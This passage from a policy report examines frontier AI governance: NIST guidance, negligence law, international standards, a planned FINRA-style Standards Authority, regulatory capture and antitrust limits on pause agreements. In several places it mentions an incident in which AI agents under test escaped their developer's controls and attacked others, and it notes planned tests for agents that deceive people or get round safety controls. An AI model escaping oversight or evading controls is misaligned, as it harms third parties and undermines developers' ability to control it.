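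Showing that a comment changed a text is harder. NIST's guidance on managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models is a useful example. NIST released a first draft in July 2024 and, after public comments, a second in January 2025. The second draft placed more emphasis on marginal risk, gave more detailed advice on evaluations, and added material on chemical, biological and cyber threats. These changes, particularly the emphasis on marginal risk, brought the guidance closer to how Forum members describe their own work.

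The Forum and its members weren't the only ones who favoured that approach. Advocates of open-weight models had argued for years that regulators should compare a model with the tools people already have. When several groups wanted the same change, crediting one of them requires evidence, such as distinctive wording that appeared first in its comment. No such evidence has surfaced publicly for the Forum, so its influence on NIST's texts is plausible but unproven. New York's amendments are clearer evidence that a text moved towards existing practice, because the ban on unreasonably risky releases disappeared between versions. But the governor wanted to align the state with California, so the amendments don't show that companies dictated the change.

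### Industry custom in court

A court can give industry practice legal force even if no legislature or agency has adopted it. In American negligence law, someone harmed by a company generally has to show that the company owed them a duty of care and caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care. Other companies' practices in the same industry are evidence of what care is reasonable. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the leading developers' practices are likely to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry. A plaintiff could use the same benchmark in court against a smaller developer that did less.

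Following industry custom doesn't guarantee a successful defence. In 1928 two tugs, including the *T.J. Hooper*, lost barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a reliable radio to receive weather warnings, and most tug owners didn't supply one. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because an entire industry may be slow to adopt a useful and available device. California's standard jury instructions similarly allow jurors to consider custom but don't make it decisive.

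Hand later expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula. A precaution is necessary if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*):

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose isolating dangerous tests from the internet would cost a developer $5 million a year, and without isolation there is a 2% chance each year of a break-out that does $1 billion of damage. The expected loss is $20 million a year, so a developer that didn't isolate its tests would be careless, even if none of its rivals isolated theirs. If the damage were $100 million, the expected loss would be $2 million, and the formula wouldn't require isolation. Courts rarely do this calculation with real figures, and developers mostly lack reliable estimates of the probability of harm. Industry custom is therefore more attractive to courts as evidence, since lawyers can establish it from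 documents.

The Forum's guidance would be mixed evidence. A claimant could cite a practice that the Forum recommends and the defendant didn't follow. The defendant could reply that many of the reports describe what "some" developers do, or what they "may" do, which isn't an established custom. A company's own framework can also become evidence against it if the company broke it. Companies that promise more than their rivals therefore take on more legal risk, which gives them another reason to word their commitments vaguely.

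Both state laws leave this route open because they preserve duties and remedies under other laws. New York's does not let private individuals sue for a breach of the Act, but someone harmed by a model could still bring an ordinary negligence claim. California's legislators added that public safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI may test some of these ideas. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state sued on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The reporting duties in SB 53 fit the incident badly because nobody died or was hurt, but the state could argue more generally that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI might answer that its controls were normal for the industry, and Anthropic's discovery of similar failures in its own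 tests would partly support that argument. The state could reply, as Hand did, that normal controls were not good enough. OpenAI already used monitors elsewhere but had not applied them to these tests.

The case is only weeks old, so it hasn't changed the law. If a court did accept industry custom as a defence, following the weakest common practice would be enough to protect developers from liability. If it held OpenAI liable despite that custom, other developers would have a reason to go beyond the Forum's guidance. But courts usually act after harm has happened, and a catastrophe could cause damage that no company could pay for.

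### International standards and trade law

A practice can spread to other countries through ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, whose texts many countries adopt as national standards. INCITS represents the US on the joint ISO and IEC committee for AI and is already working on a project about frontier AI. A Forum practice could reach INCITS through a member company or one of NIST's zero drafts, then become an international proposal. CEN could adopt the resulting standard in Europe under its agreement with ISO. People outside the Forum could change the text at each stage.

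Europe doesn't automatically adopt international standards. The European Commission says it prefers to build on them, but it concluded that ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, didn't match the AI Act's goals and definitions. It therefore asked for a separate European standard on quality management, which CEN and CENELEC adopted in July. A company that follows an international standard may still have to do more work to comply with European law.

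Trade law puts some pressure on governments to use international standards. Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards that exist or are about to be completed. A government can depart from a standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. In 2002, Peru won a dispute with the European Communities over which fish could be sold as sardines, partly because the European rules were not based on the relevant international standard.

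The Forum's reports wouldn't qualify as international standards under WTO rules. In a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels for tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the body behind a competing standard wasn't an international standards body, because countries could join only by invitation. The ruling relied on the WTO's principle of openness, which the Forum doesn't meet either. An ISO standard based on the Forum's work could qualify, and a country that wanted stricter rules might then have to justify them.

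It is uncertain how much this would matter for AI. The agreement covers goods, but people mostly use frontier models as online services, for which the WTO's rules on standards are weaker. A government could also argue that an industry-derived standard was inadequate to prevent a biological attack, which would be a strong reason to depart from it. In addition, the WTO has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so a losing country can often delay a final ruling. The rule is therefore more likely to influence governments while they draft regulations than to force them to change finished ones.

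The September call by 21 countries and the EU for international oversight shows wide support for common rules but imposes no duties on developers. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November by six countries and ten companies, contains more specific promises. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

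The Forum also uses the phrase "where appropriate" to say when developers should use outside assessors. The phrase is too common to prove that anyone copied it, but it gives companies the same freedom in both texts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Call, but Google, Meta, the US and China did not. The Call could still help spread existing practice, because a government that has promised outside testing will need a method, and the developers' own methods are the easiest to borrow.

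A national or regional law can also spread to other countries without an agreement between governments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the EU code's safety chapter as a minimum standard that may indicate which practices will shape global expectations (CSET, 2025). A company that builds a testing process for Europe may find it cheaper to use the same process everywhere. This depends on the company wanting to sell in Europe, and even then it could release a model elsewhere first or add safeguards only for European users.

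## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to start an organisation, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would set safety rules for frontier developers without waiting for legislators, regulators or courts. It would be a self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members. Such bodies usually work under a government supervisor. The three companies also wanted a government supervisor, but they now intend to begin without one.

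### From a public proposal to a private plan

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would work under federal oversight, get most of its money from industry, and have a board that included independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. It would set benchmark scores above which a model counted as frontier, wherever its developer was based and whether or not its weights were public. Developers of less capable models would be exempt.

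At first, developers would volunteer their frontier models for review "up to 30 days before release". The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that AI agents deceive people or get around safety controls. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers could release a model in the US only if it passed them. Hassabis suggested updating the tests perhaps every quarter. He also wanted the body to eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers couldn't tailor their models to pass. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

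The review lasts "up to" 30 days, so a developer could hand over a model two days before release and still follow the wording. A review before release would also have missed the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

On 17 July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, would have overseen the new body. The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. The Chinese journalist 李, summarizing reporting by The Information in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the chief executives of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. Stan reports that the draft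 did not win enough support inside the administration, which is compatible with 李's account. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became further involved.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to slow the improvement of their models, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September The Information reported that the companies hoped to launch the body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027.

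By then the companies' working group was discussing who might lead it. 李 lists four candidates for the senior posts: Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June; Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. The group had not yet contacted everyone it was considering, but 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. By early December, there were no reports of a launch, a list of members or an appointment.

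### What the Authority would do

The reported plan gives the Authority four main functions:

- Testing before release: it would support outside tests of new models.
- Incident reporting: it would write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents.
- Voluntary commitments: it would specify what companies must do in practice to keep promises they have already made.
- Auditors: it would set the qualifications for people and organisations that audit models and developers.

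The Authority could do the most to create shared requirements by specifying what the commitments mean in practice. The Seoul commitments left each company to choose its own thresholds and methods. The Authority could decide how many people an uplift study needs, what result counts as significant help to an attacker, and how long testers must spend trying to break a safeguard. Companies with identical test results would then find it harder to reach opposite decisions. But the Seoul commitments were easy to sign because they left these choices open, so the Authority's members would probably argue over the specifics.

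The reporting rules could cover incidents that state laws arguably miss, such as the Hugging Face break-in. The rules' value to the public would depend on who received the reports. If only the Authority did, developers could learn from one another's failures without regulators knowing about them.

If the Authority certified auditors, it would provide the accreditation that the Frontier Model Forum wants, but an organisation founded by three developers would then decide who is qualified to check them. The people the working group considered as scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR. METR reviews Anthropic's safety claims and would be an obvious applicant for certification, so the Authority would need rules on conflicts of interest from the start.

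The Authority would go well beyond the Forum's voluntary guidance, because it would write requirements and might test models itself. It would begin with half the Forum's members. The Forum works by agreement among its six member companies, including Meta, so Zuckerberg's opposition would make binding rules hard to adopt there. That may be one reason to start a new body rather than strengthen the old one. 李 reports that a person who had taken part in the Forum's work was sceptical, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up another organisation.

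### Who must join, who tests and what happens to offenders

The companies have not settled the membership rules. The Authority would write the benchmarks for which models need evaluation, and the working group expects the first round to leave out Meta and many open-source developers. Their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. Leaving them out would keep the Authority's early work manageable, but would do little at first about the risks from open-weight models. Without a law, the Authority also couldn't compel a developer to join, however capable its models.

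The working group is also divided over testing. Some members doubt that CAISI has the resources to keep up, and want tests beyond those it runs. CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. According to Kahn, the Trump administration replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. A private body could pay testers more and avoid such disputes. But government testers can use classified information and don't depend on the companies for their salaries.

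The companies have not said publicly what penalties the Authority could impose. A private body can fine members only if they agree to it in advance, and a member that objects to a fine can usually leave. Expulsion would hurt a company only if customers, insurers or governments cared about membership. California could penalise a company for breaking the Authority's rules only if the company had written them into its own framework.

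### How FINRA works

The companies are modelling the Authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers. FINRA writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes. It is a private non-profit funded by members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains.

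FINRA gets its power from federal law, which requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rules, and an expelled firm generally can't keep serving the public. A firm can appeal these penalties to the SEC and then to a federal court. Brokers have a large part in writing FINRA's rules, but FINRA must send proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and approves or rejects most of them before they take effect. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

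In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The judges thought the Constitution probably forbids a private body from putting a company out of business without government review. The ruling was preliminary and concerned brokers, but it suggests that an AI body with power to keep models off the American market would need a public supervisor.

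The table compares FINRA with Hassabis's proposal and with what is known of the companies' plan.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | The companies' plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | The SEC | Federal oversight | None at launch |
| Participation | Compulsory for nearly all brokers that serve the public | Voluntary at first, then a condition of release in the US | Undecided |
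| Rules | FINRA writes them, and the SEC approves or rejects most of them | The body writes the tests, at first in consultation with developers | The Authority writes them; no outside approval announced |
| Checking | FINRA inspects firms and monitors trading | The body tests models with federal agencies | Certified outside auditors; the Authority's own role is undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None at first; later, no US release for a model that fails | None announced |
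| Money | Mainly members' fees | Mostly from industry | Not announced |
| Board | More public than industry governors | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not announced |

The companies have borrowed FINRA's model of an industry body that writes detailed rules, but not yet the features that make FINRA's rules binding. They have also adapted FINRA's licensing role. The Authority would certify the people who check developers, whereas FINRA licenses the people it regulates.

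Even with its legal powers, FINRA has a mixed reputation. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokers that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled no firm "restricted" in the first year it could do so, although SLCG had identified at least 13 that seemed to deserve the label. SLCG advises law firms on securities lawsuits, so its clients benefit from criticism of brokers, but it based the figure on public records.

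Bennett's complaint would apply even more strongly to AI, where a short delay can cost far more than a typical fine. Hypothetically, if another month of tests would cost a developer $200 million in revenue, and skipping them would bring a 50% chance of being caught and fined $10 million, the expected fine would be $5 million and the developer would save $195 million on average by skipping the tests. The Authority would have one advantage over FINRA, which has to watch thousands of firms, because only a dozen or so companies train frontier models, and journalists and researchers examine each major release.

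### Where the companies and their opponents stand

The three founders disagree about how much power governments should have. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Hassabis wanted FINRA's model, while Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from its first day. Altman favoured a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and use access to markets and frontier models to secure compliance.

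The September plan is furthest from Anthropic's position. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June Amodei called for binding regulation and wrote that the release of models that fail high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed". He still wants legislation, and his November essay sets out principles for it. Anthropic can consistently support a voluntary body while asking for a law, but legislators may feel less pressure to act once the body exists.

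Hassabis's original proposal had wider support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Elon Musk called it "a thoughtful framework overall". David Sacks, who had been President Trump's chief AI adviser and generally opposes regulation of technology, preferred it to direct government control of frontier AI. All three were responding to a plan with federal oversight and a path to mandatory testing, so they may not support the version that has neither.

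Zuckerberg and Huang both questioned the need for new AI rules. Huang went further in September, calling predictions that AI will destroy humanity irresponsible and "not grounded on science". If he is right, an organisation built to prevent catastrophes would slow useful products for little benefit. The Hugging Face break-in is only partial evidence against his view, because it showed that agents can escape their developer's controls and attack others, not that they could destroy humanity. But the Authority's proposed work on testing and incident reports would also help against lesser harms.

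Both men's companies also have something to lose. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, who might buy fewer if development slowed, and Meta would face rules drafted mainly by its competitors. The two men's opposition may have made this worse for Meta, because it helped to stop the government-supervised version, and the companies' plan gives Meta no public agency to appeal to.

Other critics accept the need for rules but object to who would write them. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that developers should contribute expertise but government must set and enforce the final standards. Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but wanted a precise timetable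 for making them mandatory and also wanted independent audits of whether companies met them.

The companies' best reply is that the alternative for now may be nothing. The White House dropped its own draft and told the companies to agree first, and Congress has passed no equivalent. Kahn doubted that FINRA was the best model, but thought it might be the closest thing to regulation that the current administration would allow. A private standard could also give a later legislature a tested text to adopt. The strength of this reply depends on whether the companies keep pressing for a public supervisor after the Authority opens.

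### Five unresolved questions

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, examined the FINRA model for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, on 23 July. Vinh Nguyen had been chief AI officer at the National Security Agency and Elham Tabassi chief AI adviser at NIST. They and Kat Duffy, who works on digital policy at the Council, thought that an industry-funded body reporting to the SEC could be reasonable, but raised five questions about its design:

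- Independence: companies would pay their own evaluator, much as issuers of bonds pay credit-rating agencies. A majority of public governors may not be enough, because those governors' own interests can change.
- National security: some test results would themselves be dangerous secrets, and a body with early access to every leading model would attract spies. The more closely it worked with intelligence agencies, the more it might come to serve them.
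- Legitimacy: allied governments would hesitate to accept an American industry body as the judge of international standards. The public might not trust it either if it ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.
- Access and talent: developers currently decide what evaluators can see, one release at a time, and most people who can test frontier models work for the companies.
- Measurement: no settled method exists for assessing frontier models, and a model can change after it passes a test.

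The September plan makes the independence and access questions harder because no public official could overrule the Authority or order a developer to hand over a model. Its certification of auditors might help with talent by making evaluation a recognised profession. On measurement, Nguyen and colleagues suggest certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than one version of a model. That would also cover failures during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

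The main proposed remedy is to separate three jobs and fund them differently. Only funders outside the industry would pay to define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would fund shared testing tools, perhaps through an engineering group such as MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks. Public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. Each company would tie several years of funding to guaranteed access, including to models it uses only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result.

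Hassabis argued that the body needs industry money to hire the best experts and pay for large amounts of computing power. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because writing definitions costs much less than running tests. A government or a few foundations could fund a drafting group as small as the Frontier Model Forum, and companies could still pay for the computing. But a government or foundation would have its own views on how much risk to accept, and qualified drafters might be former employees of the developers or hope to work for them. A separately funded group would therefore still need rules on conflicts of interest, which Nguyen and colleagues also propose.

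### Whether other countries would accept it

Hassabis intended his proposed body to be the starting point for shared international standards. If passing its tests became a condition of release in the US, foreign developers that wanted American customers would have to comply. Kahn compares this with medicines, where many countries rely heavily on the decisions of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Fees from drug makers pay for much of the FDA's review work, yet other regulators trust it, which partly answers the allies' doubt. But the FDA is a public agency with legal powers, while the Authority would not be a public agency or have such powers. Conditions on access to the US market also wouldn't control a model that a foreign government builds for its own army, or weights that people can download from abroad.

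Nguyen and colleagues want to reserve seats on the new body for allied governments and public-interest groups from the beginning. That would give allies some influence over the standards, though they might still refuse to join a body without legal authority. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* suggests in its title another approach, in which G7 governments accept the companies' offer and enforce the standards themselves.

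OpenAI is also supporting a separate project, Appia, which would turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing AI systems. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents Appia as a way for national and international institutions to trust one another's checks. A European regulator might accept an American test result if it knew exactly how the assessor had reached it, without accepting the Authority's right to set the rules. Even then, the result would not give a company the legal protection of a European harmonised standard, so the company would still have to show separately that it met the AI Act.

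## How standards written by companies can favour those companies

The Standards Authority would let three developers write rules for their competitors as well as themselves. This risks regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they cover rather than the public. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, often to keep out new competitors. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, explains that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and companies know more than regulators. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise then ask for help from firms with a stake in the outcome.

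Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some public goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a method of influence, 13 mentioned advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews do not measure how often these methods succeed.

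Stigler described companies that want rules strict enough to hurt their rivals, while these experts mostly feared companies that want weak rules. Either kind of rule can favour the firms that write it, so anyone alleging capture needs to say whether they mean strict rules or weak ones.

### Which risks make the list

A company that chooses which risks to list can leave out those that would be expensive for it to reduce. Its tests then cover only the listed risks, and shared guidance describes those tests. Lawmakers who draw on the guidance may therefore leave out the same risks. The table shows how the Forum's four criteria for including a risk in a frontier AI framework apply to three harms.

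| Harm | Does the model add danger? | Severe and large in scale? | Credible path? | Too fast or permanent to put right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a biological weapon | Yes, if it supplies a missing skill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Employers' AI tools discriminate | Unclear, since human recruiters discriminate too | Possibly, in total | Yes | Usually not |
| Many people lose their jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually not |

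If one million workers each lost $40,000 a year in pay, they would lose $40 billion a year in total, which fits the Forum's rough guide of tens of billions of dollars in damage. Job loss would still fail the last criterion because it builds up gradually.

*Brainrot* (2026) argues that company-led safety priorities overlook addiction and deskilling, the loss of skills through reliance on AI. Companies have a commercial reason to overlook addiction, since addictive products earn more money, but they have no such reason to overlook biological weapons.

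The Frontier Model Forum wrote that many developers handle other risks under separate policies. Existing discrimination law already applies to employers that use AI, and the EU's AI Act has its own rules for hiring tools. A threshold that stops a release also suits weapons risks better than biased hiring, which a company can often correct afterwards. This defence is weaker for job loss, which safety law doesn't generally address. Leaving out these other harms would matter much more if Congress passed a law about catastrophic risks that also overrode state rules on them.

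### When the minimum becomes the maximum

A bill that requires only what companies already do meets little opposition, but each further requirement faces the objection that it is costly or untested. Existing practice can therefore become the most that lawmakers require, an effect known as anchoring.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much stricter bill than SB 53, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He signed SB 53, introduced by the same state senator, exactly a year later.

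| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of critical harm | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | The company's own framework decides |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No such duty |
| Outside checks | An independent audit every year from 2026 | The company describes its approach to outside assessment |
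| Maximum penalty | For the most serious violations, 10% of the cost of the computation used in training, then 30% for later ones | $1 million per violation |

If the computation for a model cost $500 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation under SB 1047 would have been $50 million, fifty times the limit in SB 53.

Companies influenced SB 1047 before the veto. In August 2024 legislators adopted several changes that Anthropic had suggested, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the softer duty of reasonable care. A year later SB 53 drew on developers' existing frameworks, and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

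The comparison doesn't prove that company practice set the limit. Newsom objected to SB 1047 because it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He then commissioned a report from outside experts, who emphasised transparency. But as Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in its critique of SB 53, those experts also wrote that transparency was insufficient without independent verification. The legislature left out verification, which most companies had not been doing. The group adds that a company could lawfully publish a framework saying it does almost nothing, and that the Act doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it discovers in a released model. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough".

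Lawmakers can avoid anchoring, however. The EU code of practice went beyond existing practice on several points, such as the financial independence of assessors. This may be partly because independent experts led the drafting and companies commented on it.

### Tests that suit the companies taking them

Developers can easily adopt a test they already run, but a test their models might fail could delay a release. If developers choose the tests, the shared set will tend to contain those they expect to pass.

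The rule for combining test results also matters. Suppose two companies each run five tests on equally dangerous models, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting the danger, independently of the others. Company A treats its model as dangerous if any test raises a warning, so it misses the danger about once in 3,000 cases (0.2⁵). Company B relies on whichever result is most reassuring, so it clears its model 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Both can truthfully say they ran five tests. But if each test also wrongly flags a harmless model 10% of the time, Company A will flag 41% of its harmless models (1 − 0.9⁵).

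Companies sometimes choose which test results to publish. Before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025, Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, according to researchers who included staff of the rival developer Cohere. The site allowed developers to withhold all but their best result. The ranking measured how much people liked the models' answers, not how dangerous the models were, but a company could select safety results in the same way.

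The best evidence against this mechanism is that OpenAI and Anthropic have treated models as past a biological threshold without proof, even though this put them at some disadvantage. Rivals also have a reason to expose a measure that favours one of them, as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan did when he criticised OpenAI's perplexity proposal. Rivalry is a weaker check when a measure suits all the leading companies. For example, none of them would gain commercially from tests that slowed internal use of new models.

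### What compliance costs a small company

A developer's testing costs depend more on its model than on its sales. Suppose a standard costs every developer $20 million a year.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% |
| $500 million | 4% |
| $5 billion | 0.4% |
| $40 billion | 0.05% |

The largest company could easily afford to meet the standard, and could even profit if the standard kept one competitor out of the market. Companies can write such a standard without bad intentions, because engineers who write down the tests they already run will produce a list their own company can afford.

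Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September that, in his personal opinion, companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

California exempts developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less from its heaviest duties, so the smallest company in the table would not bear the 20% burden. The standard would also add little to the cost of reaching the frontier. A new developer that spends $500 million on training would pay 4% more in its first year.

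Under the exemption, a company whose revenue grew from $499 million to $501 million would take on the full $20 million at once, so it might prefer to stay just below the line. A well-funded start-up could also train a dangerous model before it had any revenue and still be exempt. A threshold based on computing power or capability would cover the start-up but bring back the entry cost. Free testing by a public body such as CAISI would reduce this conflict.

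The companies' lobbying on SB 1047 fits the fear of weak rules better than the fear of barriers to entry. The bill spared small developers by covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or $10 million to adapt from a covered model. If the leading companies had mainly wanted a barrier against start-ups, they should have welcomed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic decided, after the amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Companies can also accuse others of capture to block a rule they dislike, as the LessWrong post *reverse regulatory capture* describes.

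### Rules that age

Once a method is in a law, companies that have paid to comply with it have a reason to defend it, even after it stops working well. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's amount each year, roughly the pace Epoch AI estimated in 2024, a model that needs 10^26 operations in 2026 would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028. A developer could then build an equally capable model without coming under the law.

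California requires a state agency to recommend updated definitions each year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that Congress is far slower than state legislatures, and wants any federal law to let an agency change which models and incidents the law covers. The European Commission can already adjust the AI Act's compute threshold without new legislation.

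Rules that are easy to update are also easy to weaken. Companies have often loosened their own frameworks when revising them, and a regulator under pressure could do the same. Fixed text is therefore useful for stating a rule's purpose, such as preventing AI models from helping with biological weapons, but a drawback for listing approved tests.

### When a safety agreement restrains competition

When rival companies agree to test their models for another month, they also agree to release them later. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But if an agreement fixes prices or limits output, they usually condemn it without considering the justification.

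Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applied these rules to a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. The legal risk depends on how the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little risk. Anthropic's delay in November was of this kind.
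- If each company signs a contract with the same outside auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still holds back another's products.
- If the companies make a formal agreement with one another, a court could treat it as an illegal limit on output.

A pause works best with firm promises, checks and consequences for cheating, but a plaintiff could use those features as evidence of an illegal agreement. Safety may not be an adequate defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A defendant that loses may have to pay three times the harm it caused.

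On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over an alleged agreement to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not internal documents. The plaintiffs treat a call for a slowdown by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as an offer and the other companies' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some conversations about safety would need a narrow antitrust waiver, which the plaintiffs cite as evidence that the companies knew of the antitrust risk. The companies could answer that publicly agreeing with a rival isn't the same as making a binding agreement.

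Fear of such lawsuits may already limit the Forum's work. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Meserole testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The Justice Department and the FTC made matters less clear in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. But a company that doesn't want to cooperate could also use fear of lawsuits as an excuse, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the fear is real.

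### The proposed safe harbour

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would protect some cooperation between companies. Companies could share information and assistance on six kinds of AI security risk, including weapons, loss of control and theft by countries such as China. They could also agree to delay developing or releasing a model if they first notified the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the planned restriction.

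The companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce the listed risks. The department could still seek an injunction if the arrangement was likely to increase those risks overall. The bill's protection for sharing information wouldn't cover price-fixing, dividing up markets or exchanging price and cost data.

These limits are substantial, but the bill gives the public little chance to detect abuse. The Justice Department would receive notice of a delay but wouldn't have to approve it. The department could not release the notices and could use them only to seek injunctions. Customers might never learn that companies had agreed to hold back a product. The bill could require companies to publish a summary of each agreement, with dangerous details removed, and still offer the same protection.

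Opinions differ widely on whether an exemption is needed. The article in Just Security argues that guidance from federal agencies can't stop private lawsuits or claims under state law, so Congress has to act. It was written by people who developed a similar proposal and gave input on the bill. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards, and another that an exemption might become obsolete as the technology changed. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse, and the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The companies asked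 for a broad exemption, so this criticism applies less directly to the Senate bill.

### What European law allows

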